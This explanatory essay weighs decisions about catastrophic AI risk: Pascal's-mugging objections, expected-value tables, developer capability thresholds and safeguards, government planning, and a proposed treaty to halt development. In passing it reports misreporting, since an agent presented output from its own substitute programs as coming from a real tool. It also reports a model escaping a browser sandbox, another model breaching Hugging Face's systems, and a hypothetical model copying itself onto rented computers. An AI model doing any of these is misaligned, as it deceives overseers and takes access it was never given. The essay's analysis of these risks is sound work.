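The journalist Dylan Matthews compared the case for work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging after attending a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. People there had told him that work on AI risk would be enormously important however small its chance of success. He objected that nobody could tell whether that chance was 1 in 10¹⁵ or 1 in 10⁵⁰.

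This is a good objection to what he heard at the conference, because an argument that works at any probability has the same form as the mugger's. But it doesn't describe the wider debate well. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes choice, even when the probability isn't small. Most published estimates of the risk are between about 0.1% and 50%, while the Pascal of Bostrom's story gave the mugger a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks without anyone considering it paradoxical.

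*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* argues that Matthews mistook deep uncertainty for a reason to assign a tiny probability. Someone who has no idea whether safety research will work has no more reason to say 1 in 10¹⁵ than 1 in 100. A reader replied that Matthews was making a narrower point, that the evidence might not show that a $1,000 donation has a better than 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of preventing a catastrophe. This objection is stronger, because the probability of a catastrophe can be high while the chance that one person prevents it is tiny.

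The response also quotes Rob Wiblin, who spoke at the conference, on volunteering in an American presidential campaign. He puts the chance that one volunteer changes the result at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and says he has never heard anyone dismiss campaigning for combining a low probability with a high payoff. The summary of Kosonen's paper gives an estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

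| Action | Chance that it makes the difference |
|---|---|
| One-year delay, if the risk is 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| One-year delay, if the risk is 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
| $1 billion for AI safety | At least 1 in 100,000 |
| Volunteering in a presidential campaign | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million |
| One-year delay, if the risk is 0.00002% | 1 in 50 million |
| $1,000 for AI safety, as a share of the $1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
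| Giving Bostrom's mugger the wallet | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

At the example's best estimate, the delay is more likely to make a difference than a campaign volunteer is. The chance that large spending on safety makes a difference is also within the range people ordinarily take seriously, if the estimate of the spending's effect is roughly right. That estimate is a judgement, and it could be much too high.

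The $1,000 donation is much closer to Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a mugger who exploits this similarity. He tries to get a free pint from a descendant of Pascal by citing plausible facts about humanity's future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it.

The asteroid example suggests how to distinguish the donor's case from that of the man in the pub. A donation is part of a larger effort, and an assessor can judge that effort without relying on tiny probabilities. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, it saves an expected 80,000 people now alive, at $12,500 each. Wilkinson cites an estimate that malaria nets prevented a child's death for about $3,700 in 2019, so the nets would be the better choice if only present lives counted. Safety spending would match the nets if the assessor also counted about 19 billion future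 people. No similar calculation supports the man in the pub, because there is no reason to think that spending even $1 billion on free beer would make extinction less likely.

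## How developers and governments act on risks they cannot rule out

AI companies release new models without knowing how likely each one is to contribute to a catastrophe. Their usual compromise is to set a capability threshold. A company describes in advance an ability that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. If the company can't show through testing that a new model is below the threshold, it applies those safeguards anyway.

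In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) call such promises "if-then commitments" and compare the tests to tripwires. These commitments require people to agree on what will happen when a model becomes dangerous, but not to predict when it will.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, since someone might steal it or it might do harm inside the company.

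These rules treat a model as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. In May 2025, Anthropic required stronger protections for any model that reached a threshold, and for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below one. The rule doesn't include a probability, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough. A company that accepts being 90% sure that a model is far enough below the threshold and a company that insists on 99.9% could follow the same rule and treat the same model differently.

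A similar rule would require the one-year delay unless the evidence showed that the risk was below the break-even figure of 0.125%. The worst plausible estimate is 1%, so the delay would go ahead, even though it loses 600,000 lives in expectation at the best estimate. The rule is easier to defend for safeguards that require much less sacrifice.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. A model would reach the relevant threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

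Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need the protections, but had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better, including on tests of acquiring viruses, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved more modestly and did not come close to the threshold, so the rule did not treat every new model as dangerous.

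Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could give an attacker enough help. Testing for this is difficult and takes longer as models approach the threshold, so the company released the model with extra protections while it continued testing. It also wanted practice with the protections before a model definitely needed them.

The main safeguard was a set of separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. They were meant to prevent long, detailed help with a weapon, not the release of single facts that anyone could look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, a thief would then need a long time to copy them out.

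The safeguards would sometimes block legitimate questions from users. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of requests, and it let organisations it had vetted apply for exemptions. It described the extra computing the safeguards required as "moderate".

Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. There is a good argument for starting with too much protection, because a company can relax a filter later but can't recover stolen weights. It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. An absence of attacks would not settle the question, since we would expect that from either a harmless model or a dangerous one with good safeguards.

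### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as High capability in biology, which means it might meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says there was no "definitive evidence" that it could. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with this rating. The case for releasing it therefore depended on its safeguards as well as the limits of its capabilities.

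OpenAI's main reason was that small improvements add up. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. If a company checks only whether the latest improvement is large, a series of small ones can take its models past the threshold without triggering the safeguards.

The test results were mixed:

- **Laboratory problems:** The agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, but worse than the typical expert with a doctorate. On a test of solving problems in virology, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score.
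- **Searching the literature:** SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required finding obscure papers. It answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap probably overstates the general improvement.
- **Using tools:** When the agent could not install a program for designing proteins, it wrote substitute programs and presented their results as if they came from the real one.
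- **Expert opinion:** Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse harmful requests. They thought it could save experienced researchers days of work. But they also found mistakes that could set a fairly experienced person back by months, and thought that a beginner would still need practical laboratory skills.

The experts expected the agent to be most useful to graduate students and to researchers moving into a new field. Safeguards are also most likely to inconvenience these people, because a legitimate question about a virus can look much like an attacker's.

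*Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 the following month, it gave the model's reasoning version the same rating and again said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

Expected-value reasoning can support both companies' decisions even if the danger was unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of a biological attack that would kill 1 million people. If each life is worth $10 million, the safeguards break even when the chance of an attack without them is 1 in 50,000 a year. A company could think its model was probably harmless and still find the safeguards worthwhile. The calculation would be much less favourable if the only effective safeguard were to withhold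 the model from everyone.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI's first Critical rating also began as a presumption. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

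By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws. While taking it, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser.

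Outside testers also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Despite Astra's Critical rating, neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite".

The strongest public demonstration came in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the institute's test of both models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In earlier tests of this kind, the institute had planted a weakness for models to find, but it planted none in this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to build and that Britain's National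 Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. Even one success proves that a model can do something. Failures are weaker evidence that it can't, because even a hundred of them may only mean that the testers didn't find the right way to ask. This is why companies so often say that they cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

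The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The result is strong evidence of what the model can do and supports OpenAI's rating, but it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to do serious damage with the public version.

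How a developer acts on a risk it cannot rule out depends partly on how well its safeguards work. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying until a request gets through, so OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and restricts accounts that seem risky.

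The Critical rating had clearer downsides than the biology decisions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. It also limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers at first, although security teams could have used them to find and repair flaws. The company warned that its monitoring would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the computing needed to monitor the released model as "significant".

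Even so, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a month after its first warning. The Critical rating led to stronger safeguards and a short delay.

### How the companies' rules have changed

A company that sets its own risk threshold can also change it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. This exception makes some sense if the public already faces the danger, because holding back one more model may achieve little. But if every company has such an exception, the least careful company determines how much risk the others will consider accepting.

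In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. GPT-6.2 Astra, then unreleased, was approaching the framework's highest threshold, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI still used the Critical label when it released Astra in November.

Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped the commitment behind its thresholds. When the company activated ASL-3, it was committed to not training or releasing models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. That earlier policy had an exception similar to OpenAI's: Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A company can still apply safeguards when it is unsure about a model, but the old commitment also implied that Anthropic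 would stop if it had no adequate safeguards, unless the exception applied.

Outsiders have trouble enforcing any of these promises. Mengesha and colleagues note that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, and that nobody can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Governments have begun to add legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

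### Government planning for unlikely disasters

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those with the greatest expected harm. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. A disaster that would kill all of Britain's roughly 70 million people could have a likelihood just below that limit and still account for almost 700 expected deaths a year. Some forecasts put the risk from advanced AI well above the limit, but a planner who accepts a much lower estimate, or expects the danger to arrive in three years, could leave it out.

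Ranking a risk correctly does not guarantee useful preparation. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a disease that, like Covid-19, could be spread by people without symptoms.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that planners start with what a government would need to be able to do. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself onto rented computers, officials would need to know who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to shut the computers down. Planners can answer these questions without knowing how likely such an escape is.

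A pilot study rated government capabilities against a range of AI disasters, then ranked them under several decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that help in many situations without causing serious harm, while another counted only those with no substitute in the worst scenarios. Most rules produced nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The main exception counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, and it favoured the power to contain AI systems already in use.

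If this result holds up, governments could begin preparing before they agree on a probability or on how cautious to be. The evidence is thin, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and no more than two people rated each one. The agreement may also be limited to preparations that help in many crises. It wouldn't settle whether to delay AI development, because different decision rules clearly give different answers to that question.

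### American cost-benefit guidance

American agencies compare the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, following a White House document called Circular A-4. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposes an amendment to the circular with guidance on how to do this for catastrophic and existential risks. The essay rejects the precautionary principle as an alternative, for theoretical and practical reasons.

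The theoretical argument is that officials can't avoid probabilities, since even doing nothing is a bet on what will happen. The practical argument is that officials often can't tell what precaution requires. No policy eliminates the worst-case pandemic, so a regulator who considered only the worst case would have no basis for choosing among vaccines, better ventilation and disease monitoring. Phillips-Robins adds that cost-benefit analysis is so firmly established in American government that an attempt to replace it would probably fail.

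These are strong objections to maximin, which has the same problem with the one-year delay. They are weaker against the companies' threshold rules, which set responses in advance and usually require much less than a ban.

Phillips-Robins also thinks that numbers alone are not enough, partly because many disasters follow a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which extreme events are much more common than in a bell curve. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly fall in American share prices was 26.4%. If monthly price changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the expected largest fall would have been about 15%.

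The expected harm from climate change can depend greatly on which probability curve an analyst assumes. If there is a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would cause more than five degrees of warming, a bell curve implies that warming above six degrees is very unlikely. A fat-tailed curve could fit the same 5% and give more than a 1% chance of warming above ten degrees. The expected harm then depends mostly on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, the expected loss can even be infinite, which implies spending nearly everything to prevent it. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by capping the loss at human extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the value chosen for the cap.

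Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. On that figure, any policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million, but few officials could tell whether a policy had lowered the risk by that much or not at all.

The proposed amendment would therefore require agencies to support their calculations with a detailed written argument for why a policy should work, especially when the case for it depends on a very small chance of preventing a very large loss. Outsiders could check that argument, though a persuasive argument can also be wrong. The essay also proposes an executive order requiring relevant agencies to report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, including experts' estimates, the uncertainties and possible responses.

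The amendment was a proposal from outside government and never became official guidance. The White House revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revoke that revision and restore the 2003 version.

### A treaty to halt development

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose stopping the most advanced AI development everywhere. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international treaty to prevent it. Under the treaty, countries would put large collections of advanced computer chips under international monitoring and ban research that makes powerful AI easier to build. As a last resort, they would be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

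If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a threshold rule can't replace such a treaty. The rule needs a safeguard to apply once a model becomes dangerous, and they think nobody has one that would work on a superintelligence. They also think nobody knows how much computing power it would take to build a superintelligence, so they want a low limit and suggest monitoring even nine of the best chips from 2024.

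If superintelligence would have been safe, the treaty would prevent it from saving lives and producing a great deal of wealth and knowledge. Enforcement could start a war, and governments might keep the surveillance powers the treaty gave them. If superintelligence would have been deadly, everyone could die without an effective treaty. Countries can repeal a treaty that proves unnecessary, but repeal would not reverse the deaths that occurred while it was in force.

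To compare these errors, suppose the treaty halts development for 20 years and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. In the delay example, waiting leads to 1 million deaths a year, or 20 million in total. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths, as Bostrom supposes, the halt would lead to about 1.24 billion deaths. The table leaves out the possibility of war.

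| Risk without the treaty | Expected lives that the treaty saves | Net effect if the halt costs 20 million lives | Net effect if it costs 1.24 billion lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (best estimate in the example) | 2 million | 18 million lost | 1.24 billion lost |
| 1% (worst plausible estimate in the example) | 40 million | 20 million saved | 1.2 billion lost |
| 5% (Carlsmith's 2021 estimate) | 200 million | 180 million saved | 1.04 billion lost |
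| 77% (Soares's estimate in his review of Carlsmith) | 3.08 billion | 3.06 billion saved | 1.84 billion saved |

The break-even probability is 0.5% with the lower cost and 31% with the higher one. The 31% figure is somewhat too high because people can benefit from superintelligence only if they survive it, and correcting for this lowers it to about 24%. For anyone whose estimate of the risk is between 0.5% and 24%, the decision depends largely on how many lives superintelligence would save, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk.

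Yudkowsky and Soares' argument differs from Pascal's mugging because it does not rely on a remote possibility. Soares has since put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. At that level, ordinary expected-value reasoning supports the treaty even with the higher cost, if the treaty works as well as the example assumes. A critic needs to show that their estimate is much too high, that the treaty would fail, or that enforcing it would be too dangerous.

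In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues use the book's argument to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are deciding. Under this method, decision-makers explain the case, predict what would follow from it, challenge it, and write down what they do not understand. They can often rely on direct measurements of a system when uncertainty is low, but much of the evidence about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet has to be theoretical. Barrett and colleagues have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers.
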